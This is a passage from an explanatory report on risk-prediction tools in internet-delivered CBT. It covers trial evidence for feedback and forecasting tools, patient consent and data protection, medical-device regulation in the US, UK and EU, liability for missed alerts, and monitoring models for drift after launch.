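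They estimated that feedback raised the share of patients who reliably improved by 8.09 percentage points, at an extra cost of £187.40 for each additional patient who improved. If the health service would pay £370 for each additional patient who improved, there is a 90% probability that feedback is worth its cost.

The estimated gain of 8.09 percentage points is hard to reconcile with the model that produced it. The model gives an odds ratio for improvement of 1.22, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.067). Applying that ratio to the 59.6% of patients who improved under usual care gives a gain of about 4.7 points, which would put the cost per additional improvement at about £320. The 8.09 estimate is almost identical to the raw difference between the groups, so the adjustment may not have worked as intended.

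Either figure is low for mental health care, and the training cost per patient falls as a trained therapist sees more patients. But the calculation leaves out any charge for the software, and a commercial licence could easily cost more than £15 per patient. The researchers had no measure of quality of life, so a buyer can't compare the result with the price of a new drug, for example.

### Other trials of feedback

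Reviews combining dozens of feedback trials have mostly estimated small effects for patients not on track. A 2016 Cochrane review put the effect at 0.22 standard deviations and rated the quality of the evidence as low. According to Delgadillo and colleagues, the Cochrane review also found that collecting questionnaires without a risk signal doesn't improve outcomes.

Results look better when therapists also get clinical support tools, such as a questionnaire about what might be going wrong and suggestions for fixing it. Bjurner and colleagues cite two later meta-analyses that show this pattern, one by Lambert's group and one by de Jong's.

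| Published | Patients not on track | With support tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 2021 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

An earlier meta-analysis that Lutz and colleagues cite put the effect with support tools at 0.70, so the estimates have roughly halved, possibly because early trials came largely from American university counselling centres and the tools' developers, while later ones tested the tools in more varied services. The Cochrane reviewers did not find that support tools added anything. In 2019, *Proof of Concept for an Adaptive Treatment Strategy to Prevent Failures* pointed out that no experiment had tested the added value of a plan for acting on the signal. The higher figures come from comparing trials that may also have differed in other ways.

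Many individual trials found no benefit. Hisler and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis in which about 40% of the effects from randomised trials were zero or negative, even before any correction for publication bias. Its overall estimate was close to 0.16 standard deviations, or about one point on the PHQ-9. Contrary to the usual pattern, a 2015 Norwegian trial found a benefit across all patients but none in those who were not on track.

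Feedback may also do harm. In a 2017 trial by de Jong and colleagues, in Dutch day and inpatient treatment for personality disorders, feedback possibly worsened outcomes for patients who were not on track and had a cluster B disorder, such as borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions and relationships. Perhaps news of poor progress discouraged these patients or strained their relationship with the therapist, but that is a guess. One uncertain result in severely ill patients doesn't show that Anna's service would harm anyone, but it is a good reason to look for harm in a trial, especially if therapists will show patients their graphs.

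### Changing the treatment for insomnia

The Stockholm group's insomnia trial tested adapting treatment for patients predicted to be at risk of treatment failure. Its classifier flagged 102 of the 251 patients as at risk and rated the other 149 as not at risk. The trial randomly assigned 51 of the 102 flagged patients to the adapted treatment, which began with the phone interview and intensified the support without adding new therapy content. The patients didn't know about the classification or the randomisation.

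The trial controls well for regression to the mean, because at-risk patients in both groups were flagged in the same way. The therapist times for standard treatment in this table are calculated from the published averages.

| | At risk, standard | At risk, adapted | Not at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a known outcome | 50 | 49 | 149 |
| Treatment failed | 64% | 37% | 23% |
| Therapist minutes per patient | 93 | 180 | 117 |

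The adapted treatment cut the odds of failure by two thirds (odds ratio 0.33). It prevented about two in every five expected failures, more than the one in four assumed earlier when calculating a cut-off for Anna's service. The true benefit is uncertain because there were so few patients, and an interval calculated from these counts runs from 8 to 46 percentage points. Remission was no more common with adapted treatment than without it.

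The researchers reported that at-risk patients who received adapted treatment were no more likely to fail than patients not at risk. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but patients not at risk had about half the odds of failure (odds ratio 0.51), and the interval around that ratio, about 0.25 to 1.02, barely includes 1 (equal odds). Adapted treatment closed much of the gap, though probably not all of it.

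The published figure of 69 minutes also understates the extra therapist time in adapted treatment, because it comes from a comparison with everyone in standard treatment. At-risk patients in standard treatment got less attention than average because they completed fewer modules and so prompted fewer replies. Compared with them, the adapted group got about 87 more minutes, nearly double. That is a little over five hours of extra therapist time for each failure prevented.

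Therapists knew which patients the classifier had flagged, and may have tried harder with some or given up on others. Supervisors tried to limit this by checking that patients in standard treatment got their normal support. The researchers did not follow patients up after treatment. Insomnia may also be easier to treat this way than depression.

### A neural network's forecasts in routine care

Hisler and colleagues tested the recurrent network that Prasad and colleagues had built for SilverCloud. The trial took place in an NHS service in Berkshire, where therapists support internet CBT mainly through short written reviews every 10 to 14 days. The researchers randomly gave 26 of 51 therapists access to the network's forecasts. SilverCloud paid for the study, according to the trial's ISRCTN registration, *A deep learning probability model to deliver feedback-informed, internet-delivered psychotherapy*.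 The researchers worked for SilverCloud's parent company.

The tool put each client into one of five categories, from "very unlikely" to "very likely" to improve reliably. Therapists had a training session on how to read the forecasts, but had no set procedure for acting on them and were not to share them with clients. The tool showed a forecast only for clients who started with a high enough score and completed at least three questionnaires, which was 1,034 of the 2,391 clients in the analysis (43%).

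Clients' depression and anxiety improved at about the same rate whether or not their therapists had the tool. PHQ-9 scores fell by about half a point a week, and the tool changed that rate by 0.03 points, which was not statistically significant. The trial was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.16 standard deviations, so a substantial benefit is unlikely. Clients whose therapists had the tool used the platform slightly more, completing about 150 activities on average compared with 137.

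Among clients whose first forecast was poor, those whose therapists had the tool were an estimated 5% more likely to improve reliably on the PHQ-9, in a comparison the researchers had planned as exploratory. There was no similar benefit for reliable improvement on the GAD-7 or for average scores on either questionnaire. If a tool has no effect, testing four independent outcomes gives a 19% chance that at least one looks significant. The chance is lower here because the outcomes overlap, but the finding still needs confirming in a new trial.

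Therapists liked the tool, but their approval is little evidence that it helped patients. They tended to agree that a poor forecast would lead them to look more closely at a client, and about half reported spending more time reviewing difficult cases. They tended to disagree that they would cut back support for clients with good forecasts, so the tool didn't free up time for the extra work.

Hisler and colleagues suggest that short written reviews give therapists little opportunity to use a forecast. Phone calls might give them more opportunity, as they did in the insomnia trial.

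### The blinded trial in Stockholm

In most feedback trials, therapists in the comparison group know which group they are in, and disappointment could make them less engaged. Bjurner and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling therapists without the tool that they were testing new routines for contact with patients and more intensive supervision. In fact, their manual and supervision were much the same as in the clinic's normal care. The researchers truthfully told the other therapists that they would be testing a decision-support tool. All the therapists promised not to discuss their instructions outside their supervision group until the results were published.

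The researchers recruited mainly final-year psychology students and interns, because they were easier to find and because an experienced therapist might recognise the cover story's "new routines" as ordinary internet CBT. Beginners may follow a tool's advice more readily than experienced therapists and benefit more from being told when to worry. But they may also be worse at adapting a treatment, which would make the tool look less useful.

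The trial included 401 patients with depression, panic disorder or social anxiety. Its main analysis covers only at-risk patients, meaning those whose forecast was light or dark red at any time during treatment. The model also ran on the comparison patients without anyone seeing the result, so the researchers can identify who was at risk in that group too. They will use all the weekly scores to compare how quickly symptoms fell in the two groups.

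The way at-risk patients are counted could bias the comparison. In the group with the tool, patients count as at risk only if the log records that their therapist saw the red label. A patient whose label was red on Saturday and green on Sunday may therefore be left out, while a similar patient in the comparison group is included. Such patients are probably milder cases, so leaving them out of only one group would make the tool look worse. If more than three red labels went unseen, the researchers plan to look for a pattern, such as labels missed at weekends, and apply the same rule to both groups.

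The trial may also be too small. The researchers planned for an effect of 0.50 standard deviations, based on the insomnia trial (0.59) and the 2018 meta-analysis (0.49). They acknowledge that the 2021 estimate of 0.36 suggests they were too optimistic. If half the patients are at risk and a fifth of those have no final score, the trial would have roughly a 60% chance of detecting an effect of 0.36. Using all the weekly scores should raise that chance somewhat. A non-significant result would therefore not prove that the tool is useless.

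Treatment ended in July 2024, and the researchers planned to start the analysis in February 2025. CenterWatch's *Evaluating Clinical Routines for ICBT*, a copy of the registration, still listed the trial as active in January 2025. The group does not appear to have published any results by December 2026.

### Signal, training or extra attention

Therapists or patients in each of these trials received several interventions together, so the benefit could come from knowing who is at risk, from what therapists learned in training, or from more contact.

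| Trial | Both groups had | Only one group had |
|---|---|---|
| English service | Graphs of scores, regular supervision | Red signals, a day's training, priority in supervision |
| Insomnia | A flag that therapists knew about | Phone interview, changed plan, about 87 more minutes |
| Berkshire | Regular scores, written reviews | Forecasts, a training session |
| Stockholm | Graphs of scores, weekly supervision | Colours, a manual for each colour, more time for red patients and less for green |

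In the insomnia trial, both groups had the signal, so it can't explain the difference between them. The difference could be due to the phone interview, the changed plan or the extra time, and a friendly call of the same length might have worked just as well. The trial also can't show whether the classifier chose the right patients, because no one who wasn't flagged got adapted treatment. One of the Finnish trials of scheduled phone calls offered them to patients regardless of risk and found no extra improvement in symptoms. That suggests choosing patients matters, but patients in the two trials had different problems.

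The English results give slightly more support to the signal as the explanation. The training covered general troubleshooting skills, which could help any patient, yet patients who were on track did not benefit. Extra therapy time is also an unlikely explanation, since the number of sessions hardly differed. However, patients who are on track have less room to improve. The signal also came with instructions to discuss the case, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of the response to it.

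The Berkshire trial comes closest to testing a forecast without a prescribed response, and it found little effect. Together with the insomnia trial, this suggests that services should put more effort into improving what therapists do after a patient is flagged than into making the model slightly better. However, this conclusion rests on comparing trials that differed in patients, outcomes and amount of contact.

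Lutz and colleagues planned a trial of 423 patients to separate the effect of feedback from that of support tools. For 85 patients, therapists would see no feedback. For 169, therapists would have feedback, support tools and a treatment recommendation based on similar past patients. The other 169, whose therapists had feedback alone, would come from the clinic's archive, matched on diagnosis, severity, age and sex. Only the first two groups would therefore be assigned at random. The comparison that isolates the extra tools relies on past patients, who may differ in ways the matching misses.

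Anna's service could separate the effects more cleanly by running its model on everyone and randomising the patients it flags to four groups:

- **Usual care.** The therapist doesn't see the flag.
- **Flag only.** The therapist sees the flag and decides what to do.
- **Flag and adapted treatment.** The therapist sees the flag, phones the patient to find out what is going wrong, and changes the plan.
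- **Extra contact only.** The therapist doesn't see the flag but gives the patient the same amount of extra time, with general encouragement.

Comparing the first two groups would show what the flag adds, and comparing the last two would show whether solving specific problems helps more than attention does. Alerts about suicidal thoughts would work as usual in all four groups. The service could assign each therapist to only one group to limit how much therapists apply what they learn from patients in one group to patients in another.

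This design needs many patients. If treatment would fail for 60% of flagged patients and the service wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%, it needs about 385 patients in each of the four groups, or 1,540 in all. At 600 flagged patients a year, recruitment would take more than two and a half years. A small service would do better to join a trial with others, or to start by comparing only usual care with adapted treatment to test whether the whole package works.

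## Privacy, regulation and monitoring after launch

Anna's service will probably want to start using its tool before results from any large trial are available. It first has to decide what patients will be asked to agree to and establish whether the law treats the software as a medical device. After launch, someone has to keep checking the forecasts, because the patients and the platform will change.

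### What patients agree to

By logging in every Sunday, Anna lets the service use her data in several ways. She might accept some of them and not others.

| Use of Anna's data | What happens if she refuses |
|---|---|
| Staff read her answers and messages, and phone her if she reports suicidal thoughts | She needs a different kind of treatment |
| A model makes forecasts from her scores and engagement log | Her therapist follows the standard routine |
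| Software reads her messages to find urgent ones | Her therapist reads them in the order they arrive |
| Her records train or test later versions of the model | Her care stays the same |
| The vendor uses her records for another product | Her care stays the same |

A therapist has to read a patient's messages to treat them by message, so patients must agree to this as a condition of treatment, but they don't have to agree to a forecast. Patients who refuse the forecast can get the same care that patients with a yellow label got in the Stockholm trial.

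In Europe, a service often doesn't need a patient's consent to forecast deterioration or drop-out. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which the UK kept in modified form, lets health services use health data to provide care as long as they tell patients about it. Consent is valid only if the patient gives it freely, which is doubtful if she fears losing treatment by refusing. Using patients' data to train a product that the vendor sells to other clinics is a separate purpose and needs its own legal justification.

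The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have significant effects. The rule doesn't cover a therapist who reads a forecast and then decides independently. But in a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. The same argument might apply to a clinic where therapists cut contact with every patient rated green without opening the file.

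The notice to patients can be short. It could tell Anna that a program compares her answers and her use of the platform with those of former patients, that its forecast is wrong for about three patients in ten, and that her therapist decides what to do. It should add that she will never lose the treatment because of high scores, and that she can turn the forecast off without giving a reason. If the service hides some flags at random to test the model, the notice should mention that.

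Patients seem to want roughly this. In the American survey of 500 people described earlier, about half thought AI might benefit mental health care. Most wanted to understand which factors drove their own risk, and respondents cared about confidentiality and having a say. But the questions were hypothetical, and few respondents had ever faced the choice.

If a patient withdraws permission to train on her data after developers have built the model, they can't easily remove what it learned from her. The service should record whose data trained each version so that it can leave her data out of the next one. It should also count refusals, because if patients who distrust the service refuse most often, the next version will learn little about them.

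### When data leave the service

BetterHelp, an American online counselling company, asked people who signed up about things like depression, suicidal thoughts and medication, and promised to keep their health information private. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, the company passed email addresses, IP addresses and some questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat and other firms for advertising. The Commission said it also gave Facebook the email addresses of people who had been in therapy so that Facebook could show BetterHelp's advertisements to similar people. In 2023 BetterHelp agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $7.8 million and stop sharing health data for advertising.

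Being on a counselling company's customer list reveals that someone sought help, even if no therapy messages leak. An engagement log without symptom scores is just as revealing, so a service shouldn't let an outside analytics company collect its patients' logins.

Messages can also end up in products that patients did not expect. Crisis Text Line, an American charity that supports people in crisis by text message, let a company it had founded use anonymised conversations to develop customer-service software. Users had agreed to long terms of service, but the charity ended the arrangement in 2022 after press reports. Anonymising messages is difficult because people write about their workplace, town and children. A language model fine-tuned on such messages can sometimes reproduce parts of them, so a service should protect the trained model as carefully as the messages.

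A contract with a vendor can list the permitted uses and forbid everything else. Three kinds of outsider deserve their own clauses:

- **Employers.** If an employer pays for the treatment, it should get only totals for groups large enough to hide individuals. It should never learn who enrolled.
- **Insurers.** A company that pays for treatment may need dates and a diagnosis to settle the bill, but it doesn't need a forecast that the treatment will fail. This matters in the United States, where health insurers can't charge more for existing conditions but life and disability insurers often can.
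- **Police.** When someone's life is in danger, staff may have to give the police a name, an address and the reason for concern. For any other request, the vendor should pass it to the service, which can check whether a court order requires an answer.

A service also protects patients by deleting raw logs once it has finished checking the model, because nobody can then demand them.

### Four versions of one tool

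Small differences in what the software shows determine whether the law counts it as a medical device. The table compares two simpler tools and one for urgent messages with a tool that uses weekly PHQ-9 scores and engagement logs to estimate each night who will get worse within four weeks, then lists those patients for their therapists. No regulator has ruled on these exact designs, so the entries are the most likely reading of the rules.

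| What the therapist sees | United States | Great Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of past scores | Not a device | Not a device, if users can check it easily | Uncertain |
| Graph with a red mark above the expected range | Probably not a device | Device | Device, class IIa |
| List of patients likely to get worse in four weeks | Could go either way | Device, class I or IIa | Device, class IIa or higher, and high-risk AI |
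| Alert about a suicidal message | Device | Device, class I or IIa | Device, class IIa or higher, and high-risk AI |

### United States: can the therapist check the reasoning?

American law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals from laboratory tests and sensors. It must work from medical information and support a health professional's decision without directing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

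PHQ-9 scores should meet the first two conditions, since the FDA counts symptoms as medical information and its examples of signals come from devices such as heart monitors. Engagement logs are less certain to meet them, because the FDA wants accepted sources to support the information's relevance to patient care, and login counts and message length seem to add little to a forecast. Leaving these logs out would simplify the legal position.

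The third condition has changed. In 2022 the FDA held that software giving a risk score for a particular medical condition was a device. It dropped that position in January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that it did so without first asking for public comment, which is unusual for a change of this size. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that, for example, predicts future heart attacks and strokes from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, provided it meets the other conditions.

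The FDA still regulates the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, and it also regulates software that uses daily readings to predict hospital admission for heart failure. A four-week forecast of depression falls somewhere between these examples and the long-term heart risk. It is more like the long-term risk because a therapist has days to think about it. A dark red label with the instruction to phone as soon as possible looks more like a directive, and an alert about a suicidal message leaves no time for review.

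The fourth condition requires the most work. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, so that clinicians can judge whether its training data resemble their own patients. The screen should also show which inputs were missing. One FDA example is a program that ranks depression treatments by comparing a patient with a database of studies. It remains a device because, among other gaps, it doesn't show which studies best match the patient. A random forest could meet this condition, but a vendor that keeps its method and test results secret will struggle to meet it.

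The exemption covers only software for health professionals, whom the FDA defines as people with a licence, registration or certificate from a public authority. A tool that shows Anna her own forecast is therefore a device. A tool for unlicensed coaches, who support patients in some internet programmes, is apparently a device too. The guidance isn't binding, and a company that is unsure can ask the FDA.

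### United Kingdom: does anyone rely on it?

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Under its guidance *Digital Mental Health Technology*, last updated in July 2026, software is a medical device if it both has a medical purpose and does more with data than store them, pass them on or make a calculation that users can easily check.

Predicting, monitoring or flagging symptoms of a mental health condition is a medical purpose. Calling the product a well-being app doesn't change this if its advertising refers to depression or an NHS service recommends it.

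The second test can bring simple tools under device regulation, as well as machine learning. A graph of PHQ-9 scores counts as easy to check if the maker explains it well and shows in user studies that typical users can spot a wrong score without a calculator. If the graph also puts a red flag on scores well above the average, the MHRA treats it as a device. An expected-response curve does almost the same thing, so this simple baseline for machine-learning models is probably a device too. A service that programs its own chart should get advice before using it.

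In another example, which closely matches Anna's service, an algorithm assesses patients' answers in an online programme and gives a coach a list of those at high risk. The MHRA considers this hard to verify because the coach has too many patients to check every result.

A device's class determines who checks that it meets the rules. The maker of a class I device declares this itself and registers the device with the MHRA, while a class IIa device needs approval from an independent body. Software that reports the probability of a mental health condition belongs in class IIa if clinicians rely on it as decisive information when choosing treatment. A forecast of worsening isn't a diagnosis, so this rule may not apply to it, but a cautious maker would assume that it could.

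A maker that claims class I must show that clinicians don't treat the output as decisive, and must keep checking this after launch. The MHRA suggests having clinicians record what else they based the decision on, and flagging cases in which they went against the software. The trials described earlier suggest that forecasts help most when therapists must respond to them in a set way, but stricter requirements make it harder to argue that the forecast isn't decisive.

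Northern Ireland follows EU device law, but many app stores don't separate it from Great Britain, so an app sold through them has to satisfy both EU and British rules. Device approval doesn't mean that the NHS will pay. Services may require further checks, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what is worth buying, may review the clinical and economic evidence. The rules will change, since the legal text for classifying software under the UK's new device framework is still being prepared. According to the MHRA's *Digital mental health technology* project page, work on regulating these products will continue until autumn 2028.

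### European Union: two laws at once

EU device law lists prediction and prognosis as medical purposes. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The MHRA concludes that almost all digital mental health products that count as devices will be class IIa or above in the EU. A regulator could argue that a tool that decides which suicidal messages staff read first belongs in a higher class.

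An independent inspector, known as a notified body, must assess software in any device class above I. That requirement makes AI software "high-risk" under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. Device makers had lobbied for separate rules, but lawmakers kept both laws in force. Makers will therefore have to meet the AI Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight and logging, as well as the device rules.

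The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For high-risk systems that the AI Act lists by use, including software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care, the date is 2 December 2027. A model that helps a therapist during treatment therefore has until August 2028, but one that a public clinic uses to decide who gets internet CBT may have to comply eight months earlier.

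Products on the market before those dates are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, though products intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives vendors an incentive not to retrain an ageing model, because retraining might count as a significant change.

Some provisions already apply. Vendors and services must take measures to improve their staff's understanding of the AI they use, though the law requires no particular level. Services may also use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, if no other data will do and they follow strict safeguards, which include not passing the data to anyone else. Small services that want to pool results to check for bias against minority groups, as suggested earlier, may therefore have to count their own errors and share only the totals.

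Much of the regulatory detail is still missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems is finished. The European Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring products after launch. It has also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, which could change the rules again before 2028.

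### Who answers for a missed alert

Few courts have ruled on cases like these, and the law differs between countries, but ordinary rules about negligence and faulty products give a fair idea of who would have to explain what happened.

| What went wrong | Who has to explain |
|---|---|
| A software update stopped scores from reaching the model | The vendor, and the service if nobody was checking |
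| The label turned red while the therapist was on leave | The service, which should have arranged cover |
| The therapist saw the label and did nothing | The therapist, who needs a reason |
| The model gave a green label to a patient who got worse | Perhaps nobody, if the error rate was as stated |
| The green label led the therapist to skip a worrying message | The therapist, and the service that trained him |
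| The service used the model for a disorder it wasn't built for | The service |

A vendor can't move all the responsibility to the therapist by writing "for decision support only" on the screen. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on product liability cover software, including AI, and count medically recognised psychological harm as damage. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A therapist also can't excuse a bad decision by pointing to the colour on the screen. The FDA calls this kind of over-reliance automation bias and warns about it.

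Anyone who later has to explain what happened will need a record made at the time. Suppose Anna's label turns light red in week 6. Her record should include the version of the model, the forecast with its range, the questionnaires it used and any that were missing. It should also include when her therapist opened the alert and what he did, for example: "Phoned Tuesday, no answer. Reached Wednesday. Lost her job, can't concentrate on module 5. Agreed shorter exercises and a call next week." If he decides to change nothing, one sentence giving the reason is enough.

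Staff should keep the forecasts in a technical log linked to the patient's record and leave them out of letters to other doctors or insurers. Otherwise, "predicted to fail treatment" could remain in a patient's files for years after they have recovered.

### A model that had to be switched off

Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic patient records, sells a model that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched it off because it was producing too many false alarms. Because of the pandemic, many patients now had fever and other signs that the model used to predict sepsis. Across 24 hospitals, alerts rose by 43% within weeks, although the wards held 35% fewer patients.

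The model hadn't been working well before the pandemic either. When Michigan researchers later checked it on nearly 28,000 patients from 2018 and 2019, its AUC was 0.63, far below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the recommended cut-off it missed two thirds of sepsis cases while flagging 18% of all hospital stays. The change in 2020 was easy to see because staff were overwhelmed by alerts, but the earlier weakness was found only when someone compared the alerts with patients' outcomes.

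Questionnaire models can fail in the same two ways, and the failures are probably harder to notice. If the service raises its entry threshold or adds reminders, forecasts may drift for months without anyone complaining.

### Watching the inputs

Changes in the inputs are the earliest warning, because a service can see them without waiting for treatments to finish. It can check daily whether questionnaires and logs are arriving, and monthly whether new patients still resemble those in the training data. A common measure, borrowed from credit scoring, is the population stability index:

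$$\text{PSI} = \sum (\text{new share} - \text{old share}) \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{new share}}{\text{old share}}\right)$$

The invented figures below show how it works for starting scores.

| PHQ-9 at the start | Training data | Last month | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 15% | 10% | 0.020 |
| 10–14 | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| 15–19 | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| 20–27 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |

The index totals 0.07. By the usual rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is too small to matter, yet the share of severely depressed patients has risen by half. With only 100 new patients a month, chance alone produces an index of about 0.03. A service will learn more by looking at the shares directly and estimating how they would affect the forecasts.

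Some changes never show up in a monitoring index. For example, a new version of the platform might start counting a reopened page as a new login. The staff who make such changes need to know that a model uses the affected data, and they should tell whoever looks after the model before making the change.

### Why outcomes come late and unclean

The service also has to check whether forecasts still match results. Suppose 100 patients a month finish treatment with a known outcome, and the model predicts that treatment will fail for half of them. If the true failure rate rises to 57%, about as large a shift as the one between Kravchenko and colleagues' earlier and later patients, the service needs roughly 400 finished treatments for a good chance of noticing. The first affected patients finish after twelve weeks, and collecting 400 outcomes takes another four months, so the model could be wrong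 for almost seven months before the service notices.

The results are also no longer a clean test, because successful help makes correct warnings look like false alarms. Hiding a random fifth of the flags, as suggested earlier, makes the results readable again. If the model gave flagged patients a 60% risk of treatment failure, the service could read its results like this:

| Failed, flag shown | Failed, flag hidden | Likeliest explanation |
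|---|---|---|
| 45% | 60% | The forecasts are right and the extra help works |
| 45% | 45% | The model overestimates the risk and the help adds nothing |
| 60% | 60% | The forecasts are right but the help doesn't work |
| 75% | 60% | Acting on the flags does harm |

A service that looked only at the patients whose flags were shown couldn't tell the first two rows apart. In the first it should keep the tool, and in the second it should correct the model and rethink the help it offers. With 400 shown flags and 100 hidden ones, a difference of less than about 11 percentage points between the two groups could be due to chance. At this service's size, collecting that many flags takes about ten months.

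### A schedule, and when to stop

This schedule is for the same invented service, where about half of patients turn red at some point, giving 11 or 12 new red labels a week. The ranges in the second and fourth rows are where results would fall 95% of the time by chance alone. Each service has to use its own judgement to set the other limits before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the tool.

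| What to check | How often | Investigate if | Pause forecasts if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires and logs arriving | Daily | 5% more patients than usual have gaps | An input is wrong or missing for most patients |
| New red labels | Weekly | Under 33 or over 59 in four weeks | None in a week, or over 100 in four weeks |
| Contact within two working days of a red label | Weekly | Under 90% | Under 60% for a month |
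| Treatment failures, if the model predicted 150 of 300 | Quarterly | Over 167 | Over 180 |
| Missed failures and false flags in each patient group | Yearly | One group clearly does worse | The tool is withholding care from that group |
| Outcomes with shown and hidden flags | Yearly | No difference | Patients with shown flags do clearly worse |
| Serious incident in which a forecast may have played a part | At once | Always | Until a clinician has ruled out a repeat |

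Either too many or too few red labels is a concern. A week without any would happen by chance about once in 100,000 weeks, so it almost certainly means that something has broken, though it is easy to mistake for good news. For treatment failures, only an excess is alarming, because extra help should push the number below the forecast.

The service should set a maximum time for contacting flagged patients, as well as tracking the average. If nine patients get a call within a day and the tenth waits for five weeks, the average is about four and a half days, which is not close to any patient's actual wait. If staff can't keep up, the service should raise the cut-off and flag fewer patients until they can.

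Harm is harder to count, because a service mostly learns of it only when patients or staff report it. Every quarter, someone other than the therapist could read the files of 20 patients whose treatment failed despite a green label, to check whether the label led the therapist to write shorter replies or miss a warning. The service should also ask patients who left soon after a phone call whether the call put them off.

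Clinicians must be able to pause the forecasts without asking the vendor. During a pause, the colours disappear and every patient returns to the standard routine, but the graphs of past scores stay. Therapists continue any extra help they have already agreed with a patient. The fixed rule for suicidal thoughts is separate from the model and must keep running during a pause. Before the forecasts return, the service should know what went wrong and test the repaired version on recent patients without showing its forecasts to clinicians.

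Under EU device law, manufacturers must also report serious incidents to a regulator within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died or unexpectedly become seriously worse. Great Britain has had similar deadlines since 2025. Manufacturers can report only the incidents they know about, so the contract should require the service to tell the manufacturer within a day or two. It should also require the manufacturer to warn every other customer using the same version.

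Such incidents are hard to recognise in mental health care. If a patient with a green label attempts suicide, the label may have had nothing to do with it. The service can check the log to see whether her therapist wrote shorter replies after the label turned green, and whether a message went unread for longer than usual. If it can't tell, it should still report the incident and let the manufacturer investigate.
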